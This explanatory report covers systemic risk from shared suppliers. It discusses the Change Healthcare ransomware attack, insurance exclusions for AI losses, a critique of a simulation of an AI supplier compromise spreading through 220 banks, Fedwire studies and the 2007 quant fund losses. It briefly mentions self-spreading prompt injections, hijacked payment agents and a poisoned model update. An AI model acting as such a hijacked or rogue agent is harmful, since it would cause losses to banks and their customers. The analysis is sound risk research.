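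On 12 February 2024, criminals used compromised login details to enter a portal that gave remote access to Change's computers. The portal did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. The intruders moved through Change's systems and copied data, and on 21 February they locked the systems with ransomware. UnitedHealth's chief executive gave this account to Congress and said the decision to pay a ransom was his (Witty 2024, *Testimony of Andrew Witty*).

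UnitedHealth immediately cut the connections to Change's data centres because it did not yet know how the criminals had got in. Witty said there was no evidence that the malware had spread any further. The harm spread anyway, because thousands of practices and pharmacies relied on Change to get paid. Pharmacists had to submit claims by hand. Cybersecurity Dive reported that for months the attack disrupted claims, payments, insurers' advance approval of treatment and checks on whether patients were insured.

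Pharmacies recovered first, and 99% of them could process claims again by 7 March. By 1 May, ten weeks after the ransomware attack, medical claims were back to near-normal levels, partly because practices had switched to other ways of sending them. Change's own payment processing, which Witty put at about 6% of all payments, was back to 86% of its earlier level. In a statement at the same hearing, the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2024) pointed out that Change's website still listed services it had not fully restored.

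Suppose a medical practice spends $150,000 a month on wages, rent and supplies, bills insurers $160,000 a month and has $100,000 in the bank. If all payments from insurers stop, its cash runs out after 20 days and it can't pay its staff. After ten weeks it is $250,000 short, even though its patients are covered and the insurers have the money to pay the more than $370,000 they owe.

UnitedHealth filled much of this gap itself. By 26 April, it had advanced more than $6.5 billion to thousands of providers through early payments and loans without interest or fees. About 34% of the loans went to hospitals and clinics that serve many of the patients at highest risk. Some early offers were too small because UnitedHealth couldn't see all of a practice's claims. Most suppliers could not have lent anything like this amount, but Change happened to belong to one of the largest companies in the country.

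The attack also exposed data on about 192.7 million people, more than half the American population, according to the company's final count, reported in *Change Healthcare data breach toll reaches 192.7 million* (Becker's Hospital Review). Nothing in Witty's account involves AI. The case shows that an attack on one supplier can stop insurance payments, but it is evidence about AI claims systems only by analogy.

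### A thousand policies and one supplier

An insurer can promise to cover losses much larger than any one customer's premium because most customers have no loss in a given year. This works well when losses are independent. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing £1 million in a year, and one insurer covers them all. The first column below assumes the losses are independent, while the second assumes all the companies use the same AI supplier, which has a 1% chance of a failure that costs each of them £1 million.

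| | Independent losses | One shared supplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average cost per year | £10 million | £10 million |
| Chance of a year without claims | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of more than 20 claims | About 0.15% | 1% |
| Cost in a one-in-200-year event | £19 million | £1 billion |

If each company pays a premium of £12,000, the insurer collects £12 million a year. If the losses were independent, the insurer could cover the claims in almost any year with that income and £20 million of its own money. If the shared supplier failed, the insurer could pay each company only about 3p of each pound claimed.

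Selling more policies makes independent losses easier to predict. With 10,000 customers, the one-in-200-year cost falls from 1.9 times the average to about 1.3 times. When customers share a supplier, having ten times as many only raises the bill, to £10 billion.

Past claims give little warning of this. The shared supplier has an 82% chance of going 20 years without a failure, and the insurer would look very profitable throughout. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes AI losses as still lagging behind adoption, which is good news, but an insurer would usually see the same pattern before a shared failure.

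The example is harsher than reality. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that three companies supply over 80% of the market for the large models behind AI agents. But each supplier runs several kinds of model, and most application developers keep a backup from another supplier. If only one customer in ten had a claim after a failure, the cost would be £100 million, still ten times the average. Splitting the customers evenly among three suppliers would cut the cost of one failure to about £333 million but roughly triple the chance of a failure.

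Claims can also arrive together without a technical failure, for example when a single court ruling makes thousands of policyholders liable for something they were not responsible for before. Trout and colleagues list self-spreading prompt injections as another possible cause of simultaneous claims, though so far researchers have only demonstrated these and no major insured loss has followed. Insurers also hold shares and bonds, so an AI failure that frightened investors could reduce the value of an insurer's investments just as the claims came in.

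### Exclusions, special policies and low limits

Most policies that might pay for an AI loss don't mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover, and it accounted for over 90% of their exposure to AI agents as of March 2026, according to Trout and colleagues. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

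Many American insurers have responded by seeking permission to exclude AI losses. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording much of the industry uses, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general liability policies and remove cover for harms such as bodily injury and property damage, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A hijacked payment agent would rarely cause either, so banks have more reason to worry about the insurer W.R. Berkley's exclusion, which removes cover for professional errors, the liability of company directors and the duties of firms that manage other people's money. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an accusation might be enough to trigger it.

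More than 60 insurance groups had filed for AI exclusions by the summer, and state regulators had approved over 80% of requests, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. AIG obtained the option to use exclusions but said it had no current plans to do so. In July, Verisk's Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. By then, Verisk was considering further exclusions specifically for AI agents.

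Some losses remain covered under older policies. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) says cyber or property insurance may pay when an AI failure interrupts a business. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan describe underwriters who might cover a professional's failure to spot an AI mistake, but not a fault in the firm's own software, because such a fault can cause systemic losses. CSIS notes that some policies may define a "user" as an employee or contractor, which could leave a rogue agent's actions uncovered.

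There is a small market for insurance that explicitly covers AI. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has offered a guarantee that pays when an AI system fails to meet an agreed performance target, such as a maximum error rate. Armilla sells liability cover of up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million. AIUC requires certification against its own safety standard, with quarterly tests by outsiders. An endorsement from AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use services such as ChatGPT.

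*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Several products advertised cover for false AI output or stolen data, but none covered the combined cost of one model's failure hitting many insurers' customers at once. The comparison relies on public materials, including marketing, so actual policies may cover less.

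Insurers mostly handle that combined cost by refusing to cover failures at the model supplier and keeping limits low. A $50 million limit caps an insurer's loss on one policy, but 1,000 such policies could still cost $50 billion. To control the total, an insurer has to know which customers depend on which model. Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks this. Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit from a larger market for AI cover, but insurers also say they lack data. In a mid-2025 survey quoted by CSIS, participants in the Lloyd's market said that little information on customers' AI use was collected during underwriting.

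### What the published scenarios cover

Insurers estimate rare losses by describing an event in detail and working out what it would cost. In 2023, Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies did this for a cyberattack on a major financial payments system, though their scenario wasn't about AI. The attack could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States, according to Carrier Management (2023). Lloyd's put the annual probability at one in 30 for the mildest version and one in 1,000 for the most extreme. Insurance would cover only a small portion of the loss, since worldwide premiums for cyber insurance were about $9.2 billion in 2022.

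Scenarios specific to AI are less developed. For *LMA survey maps underwriters’ views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026), the Lloyd's Market Association asked underwriters about four types of insurance. They rated professional indemnity, which pays for mistakes in professional advice and services, as having the highest potential impact. The survey collected opinions and didn't estimate what would happen if many firms made the same mistake on the same day. Trout and colleagues want scenarios that include probable maximum losses and the amount of capital insurers would use up.

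### Supervisors and shared models

Insurers' own pricing and claims systems could also fail together. In 2025, the European Union's insurance authority, EIOPA, and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) each issued guidance on insurers' use of AI. Both hold an insurer responsible for the systems it uses, including those it buys. In the United States, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners asked insurers in a 2023 bulletin to govern and test their AI and to monitor it for bias.

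These rules are sensible for a single insurer, but they can miss a problem that many insurers share. An attacker could change a shared claims model to accept inflated repair bills, and, as with the altered credit model shared by 50 lenders, the change could go unnoticed for months. If it added 2% to the £200 million that an insurer pays in claims each month, the insurer could easily blame the extra £4 million on a bad winter. Insurers' pricing systems would then learn from the inflated claims and use them to set next year's premiums, so honest customers would pay for the fraud.

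An insurer might catch this by having people check a random sample of claims without seeing the model's recommendation. A supervisor would also need to know which insurers bought the model, since ten separate reports of slightly higher claims might not look connected.

### Do exclusions reduce the risk or move it?

Excluding AI failures from a policy shifts the loss from the insurer to the bank without reducing it. Suppose hijacked agents cost each of 20 banks £60 million, and each bank has a policy that pays everything above the first £10 million. The insurers pay £1 billion and the banks £200 million. If the policies exclude AI, the banks pay the full £1.2 billion. They would probably recover little from the AI supplier. OpenAI's standard business terms, for example, cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS says other suppliers offer comparable terms.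 Under that cap, a bank that had paid £2 million in fees over those 12 months would recover at most £2 million of its £60 million loss.

Moving this loss to banks could make the financial system more fragile. Depositors can withdraw their money within hours, whereas home insurance customers usually have little reason to rush to their insurer. If many well-funded insurers and reinsurers around the world shared the £1 billion, they could probably absorb it more safely than 20 banks hit on the same day.

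But the cover is worth much less if one insurer has sold it all and has only £300 million to pay claims. The banks would get 30p in the pound, and people with unrelated claims for fires or car accidents might not be paid in full either. An exclusion would then protect the other policyholders, and the banks would know in advance that they need more capital or tighter limits on their agents. Lam also argues that without exclusions, underwriters might refuse to insure some customers.

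The timing of exclusions also matters. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers rushed to exclude terrorism. Many bank loans required insurance that borrowers could no longer buy, which held up major construction projects. Trout and colleagues fear that insurers would react similarly after an AI disaster. Exclusions introduced at an ordinary renewal, before any disaster, at least give banks and borrowers time to adjust.

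Unclear policy wording can be worse than either cover or a plain exclusion. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over about $1.4 billion in losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack because the insurers said an exclusion for acts of war applied. They didn't settle until January 2024. A bank short of cash can't wait that long, just as medical practices couldn't wait for Change to recover. Excluding failures at a model supplier could cause similar disputes, because without detailed technical logs it's often impossible to tell whether the model or the customer's own settings caused a loss.

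Lloyd's dealt with silent cyber cover by requiring its insurers, from 2019, to state whether each policy covered or excluded cyber losses. CSIS recommends the same for AI, as do Trout and colleagues. This seems worth doing whether insurers choose to cover AI losses or exclude them, because a bank can prepare for a loss only if it knows the loss is uninsured.

Insurers could reduce the risk itself by requiring better security in return for cover, but the record of cyber insurance is discouraging. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 study CSIS discusses, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover rather than on security, and that their payments for ransoms arguably helped finance more attacks. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are more optimistic, arguing that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market will develop, as one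 did for cyber risk.

For the largest losses, CSIS proposes a government backstop modelled on American nuclear insurance. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry shares about the next $13 billion, and the government is the backstop after both, so companies bear large losses before taxpayers pay. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI systems, helped fund CSIS's research, but the proposal doesn't depend on those checks. Deciding when the government should pay is the harder problem. A nuclear accident happens at one known site, whereas a faulty model could cause thousands of losses at companies with different regulators, and each company would have to prove that the model caused its loss.

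## A simulated compromise of an AI supplier to 220 banks

The Lloyd's Market Association's survey did not estimate the cost of one AI failure hitting many firms on the same day. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) estimates this cost for banks using a simulation with invented data. In the simulation, an attacker compromises one AI supplier, the attack spreads to other suppliers, their services to banks deteriorate, and some of the banks fail. When the attack starts at a major supplier, an average of 8.1 of the 220 banks fail and the loss is $1,612 billion.

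These figures depend heavily on how the simulated banks pass losses to each other. Economists had studied how losses spread between banks for decades before banks had AI suppliers, and their results are a useful check on the simulation.

### When banks owe each other in a circle

In the earlier example of Banks A, B and C, the debts ran in one direction, so each bank's loss followed from the previous bank's loss. Real banks can owe each other in a circle. In that case, the amount A can pay depends on what it receives from C, which depends on what C receives from B, which depends on what B receives from A.

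*Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (Eisenberg and Noe, 2001) showed how to work out all the payments at once. *Network models of financial systemic risk* (Caccioli, Barucca and Kobayashi, 2017) explains the method's three rules. A bank can't pay out more than it has. It must repay its debts in full before its owners keep anything. If it can't repay in full, every creditor receives the same share of what the bank owes them. Each bank therefore pays either its total debts or its own assets plus what the other banks actually pay it, whichever is smaller. Under mild conditions, only one set of payments satisfies these rules for every bank.

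Suppose bank A owes bank B £50 million, B owes bank C £50 million and C owes A £50 million. Each bank also holds £56 million in loans to customers and owes £50 million to depositors, who in this example rank equally with banks as creditors. Each bank therefore has £106 million in assets and £100 million in debts, which leaves £6 million in capital. A then loses £49 million on its customer loans, which leaves £7 million of them.

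If C paid A in full, A would have £57 million and could pay its creditors 57p in the pound. B would receive £28.5 million from A instead of £50 million, leaving it with £84.5 million to cover debts of £100 million. B would then pay C £42.25 million, giving C £98.25 million, so C could not pay A in full. A must therefore pay less than 57p, which reduces what B receives and can pay C. Repeating the calculation changes the figures less each time, and they settle at 56p in the pound for A, 84p for B and 98p for C, which means all three banks have failed.

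The owners lose their £18 million of capital and the depositors lose £31 million, which adds up to A's original £49 million loss. Clearing in this way spreads the loss without increasing it. In practice, bank failures add costs of their own, and Caccioli and colleagues describe an extension by Rogers and Veraart that includes them. If each failed bank recovers only 90% of what its assets are worth, the depositors lose about £53 million and the total loss rises to about £71 million.

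In other models, including Leytes's simulation, losses spread before any bank fails, because a loan to a struggling bank is worth less even if the bank has never missed a payment.

### Why dense links can help or hurt

If A had borrowed from twenty banks instead of one, each would have lost much less, but more banks would have been exposed to A. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) proved that the better arrangement depends on the size of the loss.

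Suppose ten banks each owe other banks a total of £100 million, and each has £6 million to spare after meeting its obligations. Depositors are now repaid before other banks, so losses fall on the other banks first. One bank suffers a loss, and the table shows how many banks fail, including that one. In the ring, each bank has borrowed from a single other bank. In the fully linked system, each has borrowed equally from all nine others. In the last column, the banks form two fully linked groups of five, with no debts between the groups.

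| Loss at one bank | Ring | Fully linked | Two separate groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £49 million | 8 fail | 1 fails | 5 fail |
| £70 million | 10 fail | 10 fail | 5 fail |

When the loss is £49 million, the first bank absorbs £6 million and passes on £43 million. If nine lenders share that, each loses about £4.8 million, which it can absorb. In the ring, one lender takes the whole £43 million, fails and passes on £37 million. Six more banks then fail before the loss is small enough for the next one to absorb.

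A loss of £70 million is more than the £60 million that the ten banks can spare between them, so every bank now fails if they are densely linked. If they are split into separate groups, the five banks that had no dealings with the first survive, but the first bank's depositors lose £40 million instead of the £10 million they lose with dense links.

The tipping point is the system's total spare money. If several banks suffer equal losses at once, that money has to cover all of them, so three banks in the example could lose only £20 million each before dense links became dangerous. An attack on a shared supplier can hit dozens of banks on the same day, so it is more likely than trouble at one bank to pass the tipping point.

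Leytes found that the loss in the worst 5% of runs started 31% higher with 50% more links between banks, and 22% lower with 50% fewer. Leytes presents this as consistent with the work of Acemoglu and colleagues. But they held each bank's total debt to other banks fixed while changing the pattern of lending, and they also showed that larger debts make any pattern more fragile. Leytes doesn't say whether total debt stayed the same. If the extra links brought extra debt, the debt alone could explain the larger losses.

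### From one supplier to a failed bank

Leytes simulates an invented system of 60 AI suppliers and 220 banks. It has 2,476 service links between suppliers and banks, and 1,400 financial links between banks. The simulation runs in one-day steps for 25 to 30 days.

Each day, a compromised supplier has a 10% chance of compromising each of the other suppliers that share a customer with it. It also has an 18% chance of recovering, after which it is immune.

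A compromised supplier can impair the banks it serves, making their AI-dependent work worse. Each bank has an impairment score that starts at 0 and can reach 1. Every day, each compromised supplier has some chance of raising the score by a random amount between 0.10 and 0.35. The chance is supposed to be higher for banks that send more of their work through that supplier or depend more on AI generally.

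Once a bank's score reaches 0.40, banks that have money at stake with it take losses. Each loses 55% of the amount at stake, multiplied by the impaired bank's score, or the full 55% if that bank has failed. A bank fails if its incoming losses exceed 94% of its capital.

For example, a bank with $1.35 billion in capital has lent $3 billion to another bank. If the borrower's score is 0.5, the lender loses $825 million and survives. At 0.8, the lender loses $1.32 billion and fails, because the loss exceeds its limit of about $1.27 billion. The lender can take either loss even if the borrower has never missed a payment.

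| Where the attack starts | Banks impaired at peak | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One major supplier | 128 | $1,612 billion |
| One mid-sized supplier | 71 | $194 billion |
| One minor supplier | 12 | None |
| Two major suppliers at once | 187 | $3,021 billion |
| Ten minor suppliers at once | About 27 | Almost none |

On average, 1.4 banks fail when the attack starts at a mid-sized supplier, and none fail when it starts at a minor one. Results also vary a lot from run to run, and the loss exceeds $3.1 trillion in the worst 5% of runs that start at a single major supplier.

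Leytes concludes that concentration matters more than the number of compromised suppliers. That is plausible, but the invented data make this conclusion almost inevitable. The most important supplier serves 194 of the 220 banks, while the typical one serves 32. An attack on the most important supplier can therefore disrupt most of the banking system even if it never reaches another supplier. Leytes doesn't report a run without infection between suppliers, so it's impossible to tell how much such infection affects the results.

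### Can sharing a customer spread an attack?

An attacker who compromises one of a bank's suppliers can't necessarily reach the others. One might read customers' letters while another scores loans, on separate computers with separate passwords. The attacker could get from one to the other through shared software, a shared login system or a bank that gives both too much access. But the Drift thefts ran from a supplier to its customers, not onward to the customers' other suppliers. Leytes acknowledges that real movement between suppliers depends on shared code and identity systems.

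This assumption makes the spread very fast. Leytes calculates the reproduction number for suppliers by multiplying the daily chance of infection (0.10) by the number of suppliers within reach (41) and dividing by the daily chance of recovery (0.18), which gives about 22.8. The formula includes repeat infections of the same supplier. Without them, the figure is about 16, still far above 1.

Leytes recommends strict limits on how long major suppliers can take to repair their systems. In the simulation, faster repair reduces harm because a compromised supplier has fewer days to disrupt its customers, but it can't alone bring the reproduction number below the threshold of 1. Even if every supplier recovered after one day, the number would be 0.10 × 41 ÷ 1 = 4.1. The daily chance of infection would also have to fall from 10% to below 2.4%.

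Separating suppliers' systems would directly reduce that chance. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a mathematical model of AI agents that depend on each other. In that model, dividing the network into separate parts can keep a compromise from spreading, and so can using agents different enough that one attack does not work on all of them. Neither measure removes the danger of every agent sharing the same AI model. Nagaraj and Lee are Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, and their numbers are only illustrative.

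The figure of 41 also looks like a mistake. It should be the average number of other suppliers with which each supplier shares a bank. But 2,476 service links divided by 60 suppliers is 41.3, which is the average number of banks per supplier. With so many links, most pairs of suppliers probably share at least one bank, which would put the correct figure closer to its maximum of 59. That would raise the reproduction number to nearly 33 by Leytes's formula.

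A reproduction number this high is hard to reconcile with the results for minor suppliers. When the attack starts at a minor supplier, an average of 6 suppliers are compromised at the peak, compared with 43 when it starts at a major one. Since the average bank uses 11 suppliers, an attack on a minor supplier should soon reach a major one through a shared bank and then spread almost as widely. Either minor suppliers are far more isolated than one would expect from that average, or the computer program doesn't follow the published rule.

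### Units and totals that don't add up

A more basic problem is that the formula for a bank's daily chance of impairment does not produce a probability. It multiplies 6 by the supplier's service share, divides by the bank's total assets, and multiplies the result by 0.5 plus the bank's AI-dependency score. Leytes defines the service share as the fraction of the bank's AI work that goes through the supplier. Because the formula divides this fraction by an amount of money, its result changes if someone enters the assets in millions instead of billions.

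The simulation records assets in billions of dollars. If a supplier handles half of the AI work at an average small bank in the simulation, with $10.2 billion in assets and an AI-dependency score of 0.42, the formula gives 6 × 0.5 ÷ 10.2 × 0.92, a 27% chance of impairment per day. For an average bank in the largest group, it gives only 0.14%. For the smallest banks, with about $0.4 billion in assets, it gives 690%, which is impossible.

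The largest banks would hardly ever become impaired under this formula, yet Leytes describes several of them passing losses to others within days. The formula would make sense if the service share were an amount of money, because dividing it by total assets would then give a true fraction. Perhaps the code treats the share as an amount and the paper describes it wrongly. Leytes says the code comes with the paper and runs in about two minutes on a laptop, so this should be easy to check.

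The totals for bank assets don't match either. Leytes says the largest banks hold 71% of all assets, but the paper's other figures put their share at about 64%. It lists 13 large banks averaging $2,341 billion in assets, 75 regional banks averaging $214 billion and 132 small banks averaging $10.2 billion. To reach 71% with the other banks unchanged, the large banks would need to be about 40% bigger on average. The difference could affect the losses, since failures of large banks are the most expensive.

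Leytes also gives no formula for the $1,612 billion, so it's unclear what the figure measures. Divided by 8.1 failures, it comes to $199 billion per failed bank, close to the average simulated bank's $217 billion in assets. The simulation may therefore count everything a failed bank owned as lost. That would exaggerate the damage, since a failed bank still has loans that borrowers are repaying. In the circle of three banks, even A paid its creditors 56p in the pound.

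On the other hand, the figure seems to leave out losses at banks that survive. In the simulation, an attack on ten minor suppliers impairs about 27 banks but causes almost no losses. If those banks' fraud checks had deteriorated, they would have paid out on some fraudulent transactions. The simulated losses could therefore be too high for failed banks and too low for the rest.

Repeated results are another reason for caution. Leytes reports that an attack on one major supplier impairs an average of 128 banks and causes an average loss of $1,612 billion. Both averages appear in a set of 150 runs that covers suppliers of every size, and again in a list of scenarios with 20 runs each. Separate sets of random runs would almost never agree to the nearest billion dollars, so the list probably reuses earlier results.

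### One score for every kind of attack

An outage, a corrupted model and a theft of customer data all raise a bank's impairment score in the same way. A bank can't pay anyone while its payment system is down, but after a theft of customers' addresses it can still make every payment on time, although it may face lawsuits later.

The simulation is least suited to a corrupted credit model, because it assumes that compromised suppliers start recovering on the first day and that about three-quarters recover within a week. Nobody can repair a model before noticing the problem, and the altered credit model in the earlier example went unnoticed for eight weeks, about twice as long as the simulated period. Leytes's own main scenario also begins with a poisoned update that no bank has noticed.

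Unlike suppliers, banks never recover in the simulation. A bank's impairment score can rise but not fall, so the bank can keep causing losses after every supplier has repaired its systems. The simulation has a "fire sale" setting, but no bank sells anything and no price falls. The setting only lowers the point of failure from 100% of a bank's capital to 94%. The main results also leave out deposit runs, which Leytes adds in a separate test.

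Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells fraud-detection software to banks. The paper's recommendation to monitor suppliers more closely might bring such a company business, but its warning about dependence on companies like it could hurt that business.

Leytes also trained a program to warn supervisors which suppliers would cause the most damage. Given one dangerous supplier and one safe one, it picks the dangerous one about 82% of the time, compared with 80% for a standard method. But Leytes wrote the formula that determines which suppliers count as dangerous, and the program receives the same details the formula uses, such as a supplier's importance and repair time. The test therefore shows that the program can partly recover the formula, but doesn't show whether it could spot a dangerous supplier in a real banking system.

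### What real payments show

The Federal Reserve has better data on this subject because it runs Fedwire, which American banks use to make large payments. *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2022) uses Fedwire records to study a real attack on a technology supplier that the paper doesn't name. The supplier took its systems offline, and more than 50 banks lost their usual way of sending payments. Their backup methods were slower, and most banks didn't switch to them quickly.

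On the first day, the value of payments these banks sent fell by 50.7% compared with other banks. Kotidis and Schreft estimate that it would have fallen by nearly 61% if the Federal Reserve had not kept Fedwire open late. Over the whole attack, the fall averaged 26.5%. The affected banks could still receive money, so it piled up in their accounts while the banks they should have paid ran short.

Those other banks found money elsewhere. Banks with large reserves at the Federal Reserve used them. Among the rest, smaller banks borrowed from the Federal Reserve and larger ones borrowed from other banks. They kept making their own payments, so the disruption spread no further.

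Under Leytes's rules, the attack would probably have done much more damage. If we treat the first day's fall as an impairment score of 0.5, every bank that had lent to an affected bank would have lost 27.5% of its loan. In the real attack, payments arrived late, but the money was still there. A central bank can cover a delay by lending for a few days, but lending does not replace lost capital. The simulation turns a technical problem directly into lost capital, with no stage at which anyone could lend.

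Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, simulated an attack on a supplier using Fedwire payment data from 2018 and a confidential list of the supplier's bank customers. They assumed that none of these banks could send payments for a day. On average, banks with 60% of the industry's assets ended the day with reserves well below normal, which the studyמcalls "impaired".

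That figure is close to Leytes's 128 out of 220 banks, or 58%, but neither result supports the other because they measure different things. Leytes counts every bank equally and measures how badly its AI-dependent work has suffered, while Eisenbach and colleagues give large banks more weight and measure how short of cash they are. Their estimates have also changed. For an attack on one of the five banks most active in payments, the 2021 revision of their working paper found that 38% of the network was impaired. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), lowered this to 31%.

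Small banks mattered more in their study than minor suppliers did in Leytes's. On 23 of the 250 business days in 2018, an attack on the right group of banks with under $10 billion in assets each could have left at least one of the five most active banks short of reserves. The attack had to hit 24 banks on average, though on some days one was enough. Leytes chose the ten minor suppliers at random, whereas an attacker would look for the most damaging combination.

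An attacker can also do more damage by choosing the right day. Eisenbach and colleagues found that an attack on the worst day of the year would do about 63% more damage than one on an average day, though identifying that day would take inside knowledge of the payment network. In *When It Rains, It Pours* (2025), the same three economists point out that most research treats cyberattacks as independent of the state of the financial system. Leytes makes the same assumption, since the simulated attacks don't depend on whether banks are already weak.

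### The data a better simulation would need

Leytes says that none of the results should be read as forecasts for real institutions. A forecast would require replacing the main assumptions with measurements.

| Assumption in the simulation | Data that could replace it |
| --- | --- |
| Suppliers can infect each other if they share a bank | Records of shared software, logins and computers, and of how past intruders moved |
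| A random process decides which banks use which supplier | Banks' lists of suppliers, with the work each one does and how long it would take to replace |
| One score covers outages, altered models and stolen data | Separate measurements of lost payments, bad loans and missed fraud |
| A failed bank's lenders lose 55% | Actual debts between banks, with their collateral and order of repayment |
| No bank runs short of cash or receives emergency loans | Daily payments, reserves and central bank lending |

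The lists of suppliers may become available first, because the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to report on their technology suppliers. But Leytes says the disclosures needed for a simulation are still being developed. A list of contracts also won't show how an intruder could move between two suppliers, because the link may be software that appears in neither contract.

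Even with better data, the simulation's rules might be wrong. A researcher could test them against the real attack on the payments supplier by entering the banks that used the supplier, their reserves and their debts, then comparing the simulated result with the payments that actually stopped. If the simulation predicted a string of failures that did not happen, the rules for passing on losses would need to change before anyone used it to set limits on suppliers or capital requirements for banks.

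Few people could run that test, because Kotidis and Schreft kept the supplier's name, the date and the exact number of banks secret, and payments between individual banks are confidential. The Federal Reserve could run it, because it has the payment records and knows which banks used the supplier. Its staff could run Leytes's program in minutes.

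## Automated selling without any attack: August 2007 and May 2010

The banks in Leytes's simulation never have to sell anything, but in August 2007 and on 6 May 2010, automated traders in American markets sold quickly and at the same time. Prices moved much further than the news could explain. Neither episode began with an attack or involved AI agents, but both are good evidence of how one large seller can affect everyone else in the market.

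### Three days in August 2007

*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) cites press reports that some of America's most consistently profitable hedge funds lost between 5% and 30% in early August. Nearly all were quantitative funds, which use computer models to choose investments. Goldman Sachs's finance chief described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under the usual statistical assumptions, even one move of that size should never happen, so the assumptions were wrong.

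Most of the worst-hit funds were market-neutral. Such a fund buys shares that its model ranks highly and sells short an equal value of shares that the model ranks poorly. Selling short means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later. If the whole market falls, the gain on the short positions should roughly cancel the loss on the shares the fund owns. Yet these funds lost heavily on 7 and 8 August, when the market rose.

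Hedge funds keep their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple one. Each day it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better, with larger positions in shares further from the average. The strategy makes money when prices reverse and loses money when they keep moving the same way. A big fund that has to close its positions over several days keeps pushing the prices of the same shares in the same direction, so losses in the simulated fund are a sign of forced selling.

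The table shows the simulated fund's returns when it holds $100 million of shares and $100 million of short positions, backed first by $100 million of its own money and then by $25 million. Many real funds borrowed about as much, relative to their own money, as the second version.

| August 2007 | $100 million of own money | $25 million of own money | S&P 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
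| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

With daily compounding, the fund that borrowed more would have ended the week down 5.5% if it had kept all its positions. If it had halved them on Thursday evening, it would have missed half of Friday's recovery and ended down nearly 15%. Many real funds cut their positions that week. This was prudent for each fund, but their combined sales deepened the losses.

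### The case for a forced seller

Khandani and Lo conclude that one or more large market-neutral funds probably had to sell out in a hurry. Funds that only own shares were unlikely to be the main sellers on Tuesday and Wednesday, because the market rose on both days. The simulated fund lost most on mid-sized companies and made money on the smallest ones. This pattern fits selling by large market-neutral funds, which had good reason to prefer mid-sized companies because small companies' shares were too hard to trade in bulk and the biggest companies' shares offered little profit.

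Friday's recovery is the best evidence that selling caused the losses. If the models had stopped working, the losses should have lasted. The timing also suggests a motive for selling, since many investors were then adding up their July losses on American mortgages. A firm that owned both mortgages and shares might have sold the shares because they were easier to sell.

The sale hurt other funds because they owned the same shares. They had built their models on the same historical data, and many used risk software from the same few companies. Competition had also made the strategy less profitable. The simulated fund's average daily return fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007, and it would have needed about four and a half times as much borrowing to match its 1998 return. In August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management lost heavily, the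 simulated fund was barely affected. By 2007, funds were investing more money in such strategies and borrowing more to do so, and more firms probably combined them with bonds and loans.

Khandani and Lo (2008) published a second paper under the same main title, using records of about 805 million trades. They date a brief burst of forced selling to between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m. on 1 August, and a longer one to the morning of 6 August. From 8 August, firms that normally profited by buying from hurried sellers also seem to have pulled back. Trading had already become much harder in July. They estimate that a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved the price as much as a $353,000 trade had on 2 July.

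All this evidence is indirect, and both papers call their conclusions tentative. Neither identifies the seller. The first suggests that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but the second says that even those involved probably didn't see the whole picture.

### The arithmetic of a forced sale

The fund in the earlier example owns £100 million of shares, bought with £90 million of debt and £10 million of its own money. Its leverage, the ratio of its assets to its own money, is 10, the most its lender allows. A 1% fall in prices cuts its shares to £99 million and its own money to £9 million. At a leverage of 10, it can then hold only £90 million of shares, so it must sell £9 million.

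The required sale equals the value of the shares × the percentage fall × (leverage − 1). At a leverage of 2, the same 1% fall would force the fund to sell only £1 million of shares.

If each £1 million of sales lowers the price by 0.05%, the first sale costs the fund £405,000 on its remaining shares. That loss forces it to sell about £3.6 million more, which lowers the price again and forces another sale. Each round is smaller than the last, and the fund ends up selling about £15 million in total.

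The second column of the table adds another fund with the same shares, debt and limit. Each fund now loses money on the other's sales as well as its own.

| | One fund | Two identical funds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First sale by each fund | £9 million | £9 million |
| Total sales by each fund | £15 million | £31 million |
| Total fall in price, including the first 1% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
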